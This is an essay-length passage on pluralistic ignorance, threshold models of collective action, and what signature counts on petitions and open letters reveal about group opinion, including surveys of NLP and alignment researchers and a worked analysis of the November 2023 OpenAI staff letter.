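In the remaining study in the appendix, 94 students gave their own attitude to a campus ban on beer kegs and estimated that of other students. Those who thought their attitude differed from the majority's were less willing to act on the issue and felt more alienated from the university. In the study that *HumanStudy-Bench* leaves out, Prentice and Miller followed students over a term and found that men's attitudes moved toward the norm they had imagined, while women's did not. A mistaken belief about a majority can therefore become partly true if people adjust to it.

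Students may have understated their own comfort to look responsible, which would exaggerate the gap. But researchers found similar misperceptions elsewhere. The Daily Princetonian's *Students overestimate alcohol abuse* (2005) describes research by Wesley Perkins and Michael Haines on more than 75,000 students at 130 colleges. In most cases, the students overestimated how much their peers drank. Perkins and Haines wanted colleges to publish the actual averages.

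Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing pluralistic ignorance*, tested a similar remedy. Some first-year students discussed how people misjudge each other's comfort with drinking, while others discussed how to make decisions in drinking situations. Four to six months later, the first group reported drinking less than the second. The drinking was again self-reported, but both groups had discussed alcohol, so discussing it can't alone explain the difference.

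### Saudi husbands

In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott studied a belief with larger consequences in Saudi Arabia, where husbands usually had the final say on whether their wives took a job. About 15 percent of women were in the labour force, and about 4 percent of the wives in the sample had jobs, according to a summary in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026), a paper about search systems that uses the study as a test case.

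The researchers invited 500 married men in Riyadh, aged 18 to 35, to sessions with other men from their own neighbourhoods. Each man privately answered whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many of the others in the room had said yes, with a reward for accuracy. Eighty-seven percent said yes, but the average guess was 63 percent.

The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their session. All the men could choose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had heard the figure, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of those who had not. Three to five months later, about 16 percent of the wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent in the other group. About 6 percent of the wives in the informed group had been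 to an interview, compared with about 1 percent in the other group. The difference in employment was small and not statistically significant.

The average man in this study correctly thought that a majority supported women working, but he misjudged its size. That error was apparently enough to influence behaviour. A husband who thinks that more than a third of his neighbours would disapprove has reason to hesitate, even if the rest would support him.

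### Climate action, and guesses that drift to the middle

In the largest study of this kind, *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024), Peter Andre and three colleagues surveyed almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. Sixty-nine percent said they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming. On average, respondents guessed that 43 percent of their compatriots would. In every country, people underestimated how many of their compatriots were willing to give.

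Bursztyn and David Yang (2022) reviewed the wider literature in *Misperceptions About Others*. They found errors in many areas of life, especially in people's beliefs about groups they didn't belong to. People's own opinions also predicted their estimates of what others thought. This pattern can coexist with pluralistic ignorance. If 70 percent of a group support a policy, supporters may guess that 55 percent do and opponents may guess 35 percent. Both then underestimate support, though opponents do so by more.

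More recent research suggests a more ordinary explanation for part of the gap. *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) reports on five surveys by Kevin Tiede and colleagues, with more than 5,000 participants in Germany and the United States. In one survey, 37 percent of participants said they would donate 1 percent of their household income to the conservation group WWF, but only 4 percent did so when they had the chance. Participants slightly underestimated their peers' stated willingness, guessing 34 percent, and greatly overestimated actual donations, guessing 23 percent.

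Across many policies and habits, Tiede's participants overestimated small shares and underestimated large ones. People who are unsure of a percentage tend to guess somewhere near the middle. As a rough model, with a the actual percentage and k a number between 0 and 1,

guess = 50 + k(a − 50).

If k is 0.4, an actual share of 90 percent produces an average guess of 66 percent, and a share of 10 percent produces a guess of 34 percent. This can happen even if nobody hides their opinion. But the model can't explain every result, because its guesses always fall between the actual share and 50 percent. At Princeton, for example, the students' own average was near the middle of the scale, and they placed their peers well above it.

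Researchers also disagree about what happens when people learn what others really think. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), a paper on simulated groups of AI agents, summarises earlier human studies as showing that behaviour changes rapidly once the true distribution of opinion is revealed. Tiede's team, however, told one group that 68 percent of people were willing to donate, told a second that 4 percent had actually donated, and gave a third no figure. The first group said they were more willing to donate, but donations did not obviously differ between the three groups.

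Kuran's account could reconcile this with the Saudi result. If people hold back because they fear what others will think, learning that others share their view should matter most for acts that others can see. Neighbours notice when a wife goes out to work, but nobody sees a donation at the end of an online survey. A Stanford researcher outside Tiede's team made a related suggestion to Milligan, that visible behaviour such as protesting may encourage others more than private donations do. The studies differ in too many other ways to show whether visibility explains their different results. Bursztyn and Yang also caution that large changes in behaviour mostly appear in studies that measure it straight after the correction.

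### What AI researchers think that AI researchers think

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of AI concerned with text and speech. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) suggested that people in the field might avoid topics they thought important because they expected colleagues to disagree. They asked NLP researchers whether they agreed with a series of statements, and then what share of active researchers would agree. For the second question, respondents chose one of five ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent, and the survey team averaged the midpoints.

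| Statement | Actual agreement | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up versions of existing techniques will practically solve any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The main ethical problems come down to data quality and accuracy | 25% | 47% |
| The field should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
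| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| Most research on building explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |

The first five rows fit the drift to the middle, although k would have to vary a lot between them. The 17 and 47 percent figures therefore don't prove that researchers were afraid to criticise scaling. The two rows on dubious research and explainable models are better evidence of a real misperception. Two thirds of respondents considered most published work dubious, but the average prediction put them just short of a majority. Exactly half held the view on explainable models, so uncertainty alone should have produced a guess of about 50 percent.

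Michael and colleagues suggest that critics of the field's standards may keep quiet in public, or that others may dismiss those who speak up as atypical. 65 percent of women and 42 percent of men agreed that explicit linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems. Predictions for this group of questions came closer to the men's answers, which suggests that men's views may be heard more.

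More confident respondents did not make more accurate predictions. Those who were completely confident were off by 20.9 percentage points on average, compared with 18.5 for those who were only slightly confident. Respondents did predict the field's opinion well on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Fifty-eight percent thought it should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and most respondents expected opinion to be split. Michael and colleagues remark that, because of the survey, researchers can now know that the field knows the issue is controversial, though this holds only for those who follow the results.

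Only about 5 percent of the researchers who met the survey's definition of an active author took part (327 of 6,323). Americans made up 58 percent of respondents but 35 percent of the main professional association's members. So some apparent errors may be correct guesses about people who didn't answer. This doesn't explain the gap on interdisciplinary work, because even among researchers in industry, the least enthusiastic large group, 68 percent agreed, well above the predicted 53.

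AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* applied the idea to people closer to the debate over AI risk. In 2024 the company surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and about 250 members of the effective altruism movement. Participants rated statements that began "I think" and later rated the same statements beginning "I think the community believes".

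Most of the alignment researchers did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. They also thought most of the field considered alignment work incompatible with advancing AI's capabilities, a view most respondents rejected. They were more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI arrives than they expected each other to be. However, they accurately predicted their colleagues' views on how promising different technical approaches were.

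The first two errors put the majority on the wrong side, which the drift to the middle can't do. But the question format weakens the comparison. Someone who is certain that 60 percent mildly agree with X may strongly agree that "the community believes X", and her answer then looks like a prediction of strong support. Michael and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for percentages.

The effective altruists expected their movement to rate work on AI and other existential risks at 4.43 out of 5, but the actual average was 3.84. About a quarter agreed that the movement should focus mainly on causes concerned with the long-term future, whereas the predictions implied that more than 40 percent would. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* objected that highly engaged members do favour such causes, while less engaged members prefer nearer-term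 ones. AE Studio replied that its sample was almost entirely highly engaged people, but acknowledged that the predictions matched an earlier survey of the movement better than its own respondents' views did. So the predictions may have been right about the movement as a whole, though wrong about the people surveyed.

Both surveys are now dated, since the NLP researchers answered before the release of ChatGPT and AE Studio's question about the next five years would cover a different period today. People are still unsure what the alignment field thinks. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* cites people's very different intuitions about where the community stood as the reason for its polls. It put the same questions to 15 researchers and to forum users to compare their answers.

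An accurate average can hide such errors. In the NLP survey, 41 percent agreed that governments should regulate the development and use of NLP systems, and the average prediction was about right. Yet 31 percent of respondents guessed that fewer than one in five would agree. Any supporters of regulation in that group would have thought they were in a small minority.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in 2026 that concern about AI is bipartisan among Americans. Forty-nine percent opposed new data centres in their area, 21 percent supported them and 30 percent were neutral. These are people's own views. To learn whether opponents know how many people share their view, pollsters would also have to ask them what share of their neighbours agree.

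## How visible support changes what people are willing to do

Members who learn that most of their colleagues agree with them still have to decide whether to say so. That decision depends partly on what they think of the issue and partly on how many others they expect to join them. A published list of names can change how many people they expect to join without changing their view of the issue.

### Speaking up as a coordination game

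Take one of the 200 members who privately reject the standard test. If she criticises it at the annual meeting along with enough others, she gains 4, which stands for the relief of speaking her mind and a share of the credit. If she turns out to be nearly alone, the damage to her standing costs her 6. Silence leaves her at 0. Let q be the probability she gives to having enough company. Her expected payoff from speaking is then

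4q − 6(1 − q) = 10q − 6,

which is positive when q is greater than 0.6. In general, with a gain of g and a loss of l, she speaks when q is greater than l / (g + l). She can be certain that the test is worthless and still do better to keep quiet at q = 0.5.

Either a smaller penalty for standing alone or a higher chance of company, q, could get her to speak. If the association protected its critics so well that the penalty fell to 1, she would need only a 20 percent chance of company. A list of names raises q without changing the penalty.

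Small changes in what she believes about each colleague can have a large effect on q. Suppose she is one of ten critics on a committee and needs at least three of the other nine to speak. If she thinks each will speak with a probability of 30 percent, independently, the chance that at least three will is 54 percent, and she says nothing. At 40 percent each, the chance is 77 percent, and she speaks. Underestimating each colleague's probability by 10 points would therefore be enough to silence her, and the Saudi husbands underestimated their neighbours' support by 24 points.

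Her colleagues are making the same calculation about her, so common p-belief, the graded version of common knowledge, is useful here. If every critic who reads the newsletter page is more than 60 percent sure that enough other critics have read it too, each of them will want to speak, provided the other readers do the same. Private conversations that leave her only about 50 percent sure, like the messages in the e-mail game, don't give her enough confidence to speak.

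But silence is also stable. If the critics all expect each other to read the page and stay silent, silence is the best choice for each of them. A list makes it possible for them to act together, but someone may still have to propose what to do and when.

### Does common knowledge change what people do?

In 2014 a group of psychologists tested whether people respond to common knowledge when money is at stake. Participants chose between working alone for a certain profit and working with a partner for a higher profit, which they received only if the partner also chose joint work. The researchers told each partner separately what joint work would pay, sent both a messenger with the information, or announced it over a loudspeaker. More participants tried to work together after the loudspeaker announcement than after either of the other methods.

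Participants in the messenger condition knew the same payoffs as those who heard the loudspeaker, so ignorance of the payoffs can't explain why they behaved differently. The conditions differed in how much participants could assume about their partner's knowledge. Julian De Freitas and three co-authors reviewed this and related experiments in 2019 and concluded that people treat common knowledge as different in kind from merely shared knowledge, and use the distinction in settings including trade and moral condemnation.

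Deutchman, Amir and colleagues (2021) studied larger groups in *Common Knowledge Promotes Cooperation in the Threshold Public Goods Game*. In this game, each member can keep some money or give it to a shared project. The project succeeds only if enough members contribute, and then everyone benefits, including those who kept their money. In two studies totaling 4,111 participants, the researchers varied the number of contributions required and what participants knew about each other's knowledge of that number. People were more likely to contribute when the number was common knowledge than when they knew it only privately.

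Participants with common knowledge also expected more of their group to contribute and were more certain of this, and both differences seemed to explain part of the effect. However, the researchers did not vary these expectations, so they can't show that the expectations caused people to contribute. Participants learned about a requirement, not about anyone's support. The closest parallel is an organiser announcing in front of everyone that 100 signatures will force a debate. A published list goes further by showing readers that particular people have already committed themselves.

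### Thresholds and launch lists

In the games so far, everyone decides at once, but signatures usually arrive one after another, and later signers can see the earlier ones. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter describes such situations by giving each person a threshold, which is the number or proportion of others who must act before she will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for her. Granovetter expects teachers without tenure, for instance, to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured teachers.

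His example is a crowd of 100 people in a square who might start a riot. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in, which makes two, enough for the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody joins because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. Changing one person out of 100 reduces the number of rioters from 100 to one. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

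An organiser can start a chain reaction in the second crowd by recruiting one more person. Suppose the 100 people are potential signers of a letter, with thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 99. If the organiser publishes the letter with only the first person's name, nobody else signs. If she first persuades one of the two people with threshold 2 and publishes both names, the other person with threshold 2 sees two signatures and signs. With three signatures on the letter, the person with threshold 3 signs too, and the list grows to 100.

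When the second signer agrees, the letter is still one name short of her threshold. The organiser therefore has to convince her that more people will follow, or promise to hold the letter back until they have. Some organisers formalise this promise with conditional signatures, which count only if enough others sign.

Granovetter states the general rule as an equation. Let r(t) be the proportion of people who have joined by step t, and let F(x) be the proportion whose threshold is x or lower. Then

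r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

The process stops when the proportion who have joined equals the proportion who are satisfied with that level of company.

Thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99 are unlikely in practice, so Granovetter also considers a bell curve with an average threshold of 25. If people's thresholds are close together, hardly anyone acts. As the spread widens, the number who end up acting rises slowly to about six. Once the standard deviation passes about 12.2, that number jumps to almost 100, although the average threshold is still 25.

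The same bell curve shows how long a launch list has to be. With a standard deviation of 10, a letter published without any names attracts about one signer. If the organiser privately recruits the 12 people with the lowest thresholds, the list stays at 12, because only about ten people would sign a letter with 12 names and they are already on it. If she recruits 16, about 18 people would sign, so two more join. The count then rises from 18 to 24, to 46, to 98 and finally to all 100 people.

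This is a good reason to gather signatures before publishing anything. If a letter collects names in public from the first day, early visitors see a low count, and those who leave without signing may not come back. Until publication, a signer also risks little, since only the organiser and perhaps the other signers know her name. But the organiser can't see people's thresholds, so she doesn't know whether she needs 12 names or 16. If she stops too early, she can miss almost all the signatures she could have had, so she has reason to collect more than she thinks she needs.

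Who has signed also matters. In one of Granovetter's examples, 48 people in a crowd of 100 have joined a riot, and a man with a threshold of 50 percent is deciding whether to join. He knows 20 people in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined. If each friend counts twice as much to him as a stranger, he sees the equivalent of 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 percent, so he joins. Similarly, a launch list with many names from one department may persuade people in that department but not others.

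Friendship can also stop a cascade. When Granovetter's team gave friends extra weight in simulations of the original crowd, in which all 100 people join, the most common result was usually a single rioter. Chance can stop one too. When crowds are drawn at random from a large city with evenly spread thresholds, about half end with one rioter or none, because nobody starts or because nobody has a threshold of exactly 1. A letter may therefore fail despite a sympathetic public because of who happened to see it first.

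The model does not account for people's ability to look ahead. Someone with a threshold of 2 could sign at once if she foresees that others will follow. But to count on this, she needs to know the others' thresholds and trust that they know hers, which brings back the problem of what people know about each other.

### Showing people the count

In *Social information and political participation on the internet*, Margetts, John and colleagues (2011) tested how a visible signature count affects people deciding whether to sign a petition. They asked 668 people to consider six petitions online, on subjects such as cluster bombs, whaling and climate change. A control group of 173 saw the petitions without any count. The other 495 saw two petitions with more than a million signatures, two with between 100 and a million, and two with fewer than 100. The counts were real, because the researchers had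 found several existing petitions of different sizes on each subject.

| Count shown | Share of petitions signed |
|---|---|
| None | 61.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 60.6% |
| Between 100 and a million | 63.4% |
| More than a million | 66.7% |

Only the last group differed from the control group by more than chance could easily explain. Neither a small count nor one of several hundred thousand had a measurable effect on signing. Above a million, additional signatures made no consistent difference. The largest increase was for a fair trade petition with 17.8 million signatures, but the researchers found no general relationship between the size of the count and signing.

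Margetts and colleagues suggest that a million signatures may be a memorable figure that makes a petition look capable of succeeding. They didn't tell participants how many people could have signed, so participants couldn't have judged the count as a proportion. The figure is unlikely to apply to a professional letter, where 300 names might be the entire field.

Participants could also give 20 pence of their fee to each cause. About two thirds of those who signed donated, but none of the counts had a clear effect on donations. The researchers think people may have higher thresholds for giving money than for signing.

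The experiment probably understates how much a tally can encourage someone who is afraid to speak. More than three quarters of participants already agreed with even the least popular petition. They gave a name and address to show they were willing to sign, but their choices stayed anonymous, and nobody was going to criticise them for opposing whaling. They could learn from the count that a petition had a chance, but they did not need safety in numbers. In the payoff example, this is like raising q for someone who loses almost nothing by standing alone.

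### When another supporter makes one's own effort seem unnecessary

If the association drops a useless test, members who said nothing benefit too, so each may hope that others will speak up. This differs from the example of the critic at the annual meeting, who gained only if she spoke.

Suppose five critics could each give up a weekend to write a report that would discredit the test, and three of them would be enough to finish it. Success is worth 4 to each critic whether or not she helped, a weekend costs 1, and nobody gets into trouble. One critic's help makes a difference only if exactly two of the other four also help. If each of them does so with probability h, the chance of this is

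6h²(1 − h)².

Helping is worth her weekend if this chance is above 25 percent. When h is 20 percent, the chance is about 15 percent, because the report will probably fail even if she helps. When h is 50 percent, the chance is 37.5 percent, so she helps. When h is 80 percent, the chance is back to about 15 percent, because the others will probably manage without her. So she becomes more willing to help as h rises from 20 to 50 percent, and less willing as it rises further.

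Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, found evidence of the discouraging effect in Hong Kong. They studied the march of 1 July 2016, one of the city's yearly pro-democracy protests. A week before the march, students at one university said whether they planned to go and guessed what share of the other participants planned to go, with a small reward for accuracy. The true figure was 17 percent. The day before the march, the researchers gave this figure to a randomly chosen two thirds of the students. Two weeks after the march, 1,234 students reported whether they had gone.

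| First guess | Effect of the figure on expected turnout | Marched, among those given the figure | Marched, among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | Up by 4.5 points | 8 of 585 (1.4%) | 10 of 288 (3.5%) |
| Above 17% | Down by 9.5 points | 18 of 248 (7.3%) | 1 of 113 (0.9%) |

Students were less likely to march if they learned that more of their classmates planned to go than they had thought, and more likely if they learned that fewer did. Across both groups, each extra percentage point of expected turnout reduced a student's own chance of going by about half a percentage point.

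These percentages rest on only 37 marchers, so a few different decisions would have changed the size of the effect considerably. The drop in the first group is only weakly significant by itself, but the rise in the second is much harder to explain by chance. Cantoni and colleagues checked their results by assigning students to imaginary treatment groups 10,000 times and found similar levels of significance.

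The students reported their own attendance, and under an authoritarian government they might not have answered honestly. But they were no more likely to support independence for Hong Kong in list experiments than when asked directly. They did conceal some support for political violence when asked directly, so the method seems able to detect dishonesty. If students had wanted to please the researchers, they would probably have claimed to march more often after hearing that marching was popular.

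Cantoni and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the result. A large turnout benefits every supporter, including those who stay home, so some may leave the marching to others. Students also believed that a bigger protest was more likely to succeed but more likely to provoke a violent crackdown. Finally, marching in a small protest may show commitment better than marching in a large one. Those who marched after learning that turnout would be lower than they expected had more politically extreme friends than other marchers did. The researchers consider this evidence suggestive and can't say which reason mattered most.

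They also warn against expecting the same effect everywhere. Hong Kong's marches were part of a long-running movement, and the city's government still protected basic rights of assembly at the time, so a student who missed one march could join the next. In a single uprising that will either remove a dictator or be crushed, each additional protester may do more to protect the others. Even at the same march, the effect might have reversed at a different level of turnout.

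Seeing one more person support an effort is most likely to encourage people when they are afraid of standing alone, or when the effort still looks too weak to succeed. It is most likely to discourage them when they feel safe, the work is tiring or expensive, and others already seem able to finish it.

Signing a letter is usually the first kind of situation. It takes a minute, and each additional name makes the others less conspicuous. In the petition experiment, even counts in the millions didn't put people off. Someone who signs to be noticed may be put off, since the twentieth name on a list attracts more attention than the five-thousandth. The work that follows a letter, such as drafting a new standard or paying for a study, is closer to the report that three people can finish.

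Common knowledge can make people less willing to help when one volunteer may be enough. The review by De Freitas and his co-authors includes experiments in which someone needed help from at least one volunteer. When the need was common knowledge, participants in groups of five were less likely to help than participants in pairs, because each could expect someone else to step in. An announcement that 200 members have promised to work on a replacement for the test could likewise make other members less likely to offer.

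An organiser who needs volunteers might therefore do better to publish how many more are needed. Margetts and colleagues proposed testing something similar for petitions, by showing the count as a percentage of the signatures needed for success. Early visitors would see that their signatures matter, but once a petition reached its goal, people might be discouraged from signing because another signature would probably make no difference.

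Getting people to act once may make them more likely to act again. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2019), in *Persistent Political Engagement*, used indirect incentives to get randomly chosen Hong Kong students to attend one protest. These students were more likely to attend another protest a year later, although their political beliefs and preferences had not changed. If signatures work the same way, a member who signs a letter because she sees enough other names on it may need less encouragement the next time. However, an incentive from researchers differs from seeing colleagues' names, and marchers have far more contact with other supporters than signers do.

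## What the number of signers reveals about the group

In the newsletter example, 200 of the association's 300 members rejected the standard test, and all 200 signed. Not every supporter signs a real letter, so a reader who sees 200 names has to estimate how many other members agree. That estimate depends on how readily people sign.

### The tally equation

Let N be the number of people who could sign and f the fraction of them who agree with the text. Those who agree sign with probability a, and those who disagree sign with probability d. The expected tally is then

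N(fa + (1 − f)d).

The first term in the brackets stands for sincere signatures. The second stands for signatures from people who don't agree with the statement but signed anyway, perhaps because a manager asked them to or because they didn't read it closely.

Suppose a letter collects 100 signatures in a profession of 1,000, and nobody who disagrees signs it, so d is zero. Then f times a must equal 0.1. This holds if 10 percent of the profession agrees and all of them sign, or if the whole profession agrees and 10 percent sign.

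When d is near zero, f must be at least 10 percent, because a can't be higher than 100 percent. The tally therefore sets a minimum for agreement but no maximum. The minimum can be useful, because a critic who thought she had five allies learns that she has about a hundred. But an opponent who says that 90 percent of the profession refused to support the letter is treating the minimum as a maximum.

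A small d can lower the floor a lot. If t is the share of people who signed, rearranging the equation gives

f = (t − d) / (a − d).

Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 sign a statement. If every supporter signs and 5 percent of opponents also sign, only about 5 percent of the group supports the statement. Few of the roughly 950 opponents sign, but they still supply nearly half the names because they far outnumber the supporters.

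If people decide independently, a letter expected to get 100 signatures will usually get between 80 and 120. This random variation is small compared with the uncertainty about a. But people influence each other, so a single person can change a sharply, as in Granovetter's crowds. This also makes it risky to compare two letters from the same profession. If next year's letter gets 200 names, agreement may have doubled, or this year's 100 names may have made signing feel safer.

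N can be uncertain too. Perhaps the organiser e-mailed her letter to 150 acquaintances and 100 of them signed. Two thirds is a high rate, but she probably chose people she expected to agree, and the other 850 members of the profession never saw the letter.

### What a missing signature shows

The same quantities give the probability that someone who didn't sign nevertheless agrees:

f(1 − a) / [f(1 − a) + (1 − f)(1 − d)].

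Suppose 60 percent of a profession's 1,000 members agree with a letter, 10 percent of those who agree sign it, and no opponent does. Then 60 people sign, and the 940 who don't include 540 supporters and 400 opponents. The probability that someone who didn't sign agrees with the letter is 540/940, or about 0.57, compared with 0.60 for any member before the letter appeared. A missing signature barely changes the estimate, and a journalist who counted the missing names as opposition would be wrong about most of them.

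If 90 percent of supporters sign, the non-signers are 60 supporters and the same 400 opponents, so the probability that a non-signer agrees drops to 13 percent. Not signing is good evidence of disagreement only when nearly everyone who agrees can be expected to sign.

What a particular person's missing signature reveals depends on how likely she is to sign a statement she agrees with. People notice when a professor who has signed every open letter in her field for ten years doesn't sign one. But if a colleague never signs anything as a matter of principle, her absence is no evidence of what she believes.

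### What raises and lowers the two rates

A person who agrees with a letter must pass several steps before her name appears. Suppose half of those who agree see the letter, half of those who see it find time to read it, 80 percent of the readers accept the wording, and half of those who accept it are willing to be named. Multiplying these rates gives a signing rate a of 10 percent among those who agree, although no step stops more than half the people who reach it.

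The first step may account for much of the loss. The British prime minister's office once ran a website where anyone could start a petition, and those with 500 signatures received an official response. According to *Petition Growth and Success Rates* (2013), 94 percent of the petitions failed to reach that number, in a country of about 60 million people. Petitions were most active when new, and most went quiet after a couple of months, though they typically stayed open for a year. When Margetts and colleagues showed petitions directly to participants, the participants signed about 60 percent of them. Those petitions were on popular subjects and the participants were paid, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is too large for opinion alone to explain.

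A statement loses potential signers as it gets longer. If a letter makes three claims and each is acceptable to 80 percent of readers, independently of the others, only about half will accept all three. Some people who accept every word still won't sign because they distrust the organisers or don't want to be associated with the other signers.

Employers can keep almost everyone who agrees with a statement from signing it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that in June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns about risk. The eleven were a tiny share of the people who had worked at OpenAI by then, but this doesn't show that few others there had concerns, because the agreements described in the letter could have kept them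 quiet too.

Social pressure can make both supporters and opponents more likely to sign. If colleagues pass a sheet around a meeting, supporters who would otherwise have forgotten will sign, as will some opponents who don't want to pass it on without signing. How much pressure a signer feels depends partly on who will see her name. The prime minister's website listed the first 500 signers of each petition by name, and later signers added only to the count. *Investigating Political Participation and Social Information Using Big Data* (2014) describes a successor site that showed the count but named only the petition's creator. Hiding names protects both people who are afraid to be seen signing and people who are afraid to be seen refusing.

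### Why a costly signature says more about the signer

How strongly a signature suggests that the signer agrees depends on how many times more likely people who agree are to sign than people who disagree. Suppose half of 1,000 people agree with a statement. In a free online poll, 60 percent of those who agree click "yes", and so do 20 percent of those who disagree, because they are careless or want to please someone. That makes 300 sincere clicks and 100 others, so three-quarters of the "yes" clicks are sincere.

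Now suppose that people might lose their jobs for signing the same statement. Only 10 percent of those who agree sign, along with 0.4 percent of those who disagree. The list has 52 names, of which 50 (96 percent) are sincere. The risk lowered both signing rates, but it lowered the rate among those who disagree proportionally far more, because hardly anyone risks a job for a claim they reject.

But this gives readers a worse picture of the group. They can trust nearly all of the 52 names but learn very little about the other 948 people.

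A requirement for signing helps in this way only if it deters insincere signers more than sincere ones. A $20 fee mostly deters people who are short of money, whatever they believe. Requiring a sworn statement works better because the penalty for perjury applies only to people who knowingly say something false.

Many open letters are no harder to sign for people who don't mean it than for people who do. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed one that asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, and that July he announced his own AI company, xAI. He may have wanted a pause and decided to compete when none came, but he could have signed just as easily without wanting one.

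Refusing to sign can also get people into trouble. When it does, people who disagree sign to avoid that trouble, so a signature is weak evidence of what someone believes and a refusal is more informative.

### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. On Sunday night Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, told employees that Altman would not return. Dozens then announced internally that they were quitting, Efrati reported in *Dozens of Staffers Quit OpenAI After Sutskever Says Altman Won’t Return*.

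On Monday, a letter to the board demanded that the directors resign and bring Altman back. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reported around 500 signers at first, including several executives, and more than 700 by the afternoon. For the final count, Wired's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* gave more than 730, while The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gave 747 out of 770 by the end of the day.

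Unusually, outsiders knew how many people could have signed. Even the lower figure of 700 signers was 91 percent of the staff. If d was near zero, at least 91 percent must have agreed, but such a low d is hard to believe. It also isn't obvious what the signers were agreeing with.

Sutskever's signature shows the difficulty. Testifying in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He had helped remove Altman, then signed the letter asking for him back. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports his explanation that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman testified that he did not accept the witnesses' portrayal of him as dishonest.

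Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who also signed, gave a related reason at the trial. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports that she feared the staff would end up at Microsoft without Altman, and she expected Microsoft to be even less committed to AI safety. Both witnesses were looking back after two and a half years, and Musk's lawyers had called Campbell to support their case. If their accounts are right, both sincerely wanted Altman back because the alternative looked worse, though Sutskever, at least, believed he was an untrustworthy chief executive. The letter could therefore show nearly unanimous support for Altman's return and still be a poor guide to whether the signers trusted him in the job.

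Many employees also had money at stake. They were selling shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital, and possibly to others, at a price that valued OpenAI at 86 billion dollars. The buyers hadn't yet paid, and Fortune (2023) judged that the deal would almost certainly fail without Altman. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* reports that one employee later told Business Insider that Altman was not the best chief executive but that millions of dollars were at stake.

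Employees also faced pressure from colleagues and bosses. Wccftech, relaying the same Business Insider reporting, says some employees felt pushed to sign. In *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*, Greg Brockman, a co-founder who lost his board seat when Altman was fired, recalls employees crowding into backyards around the Bay Area to hear speeches about what to do next. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, testified that the board heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning staff to say there had been an "evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Her account was secondhand, and she had been on the losing side.

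Once 747 people had signed, only 23 names were missing, few enough for a returning chief executive to read in a minute. An employee with doubts could foresee this on Monday afternoon, and some may have signed for that reason, without anyone needing to threaten them. That would be preference falsification in Kuran's sense.

Signing the letter carried little risk. The signers wrote only that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. Other employers were also eager to hire them. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) describes the heads of Microsoft and Salesforce competing for OpenAI's staff. A former employee later called the threat to leave "sort of a bluff". The people who announced on Sunday night that they were quitting had taken a larger risk, though they too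 could change their minds.

The equation's result depends heavily on the doubters. This example assumes that 98 percent of those who agreed signed, and it uses the lower count of 700.

| Share of those who disagreed but signed anyway (d) | Share of staff who agreed (f) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 93% |
| 60% | 81% |
| 80% | 61% |
| 90% | 11% |

The count of 747 signers doesn't establish how many of the staff agreed with the statement. If every supporter and 95 percent of the doubters signed, only 40 percent of the staff would have agreed with it. The anonymous interviews make it likely that some doubters signed, but a handful of quotations can't establish whether 10 percent of the doubters did or 80 percent.

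In the 80 percent row, learning that someone signed raises the probability that she agreed only from 61 to 65 percent, while learning that she didn't sign lowers it to 13 percent. So the missing names at OpenAI probably carried more information than the hundreds on the list, though some of the people who didn't sign may have been travelling or asleep, since most of the signing took place within a day. In the earlier example of the profession, by contrast, a missing name was almost worthless as evidence because few supporters signed.

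The order in which people signed may not separate the enthusiasts from those who gave in. By Brockman's account, so many people tried to sign that Google Docs temporarily crashed, so some may have signed late because of problems with the document rather than reluctance.

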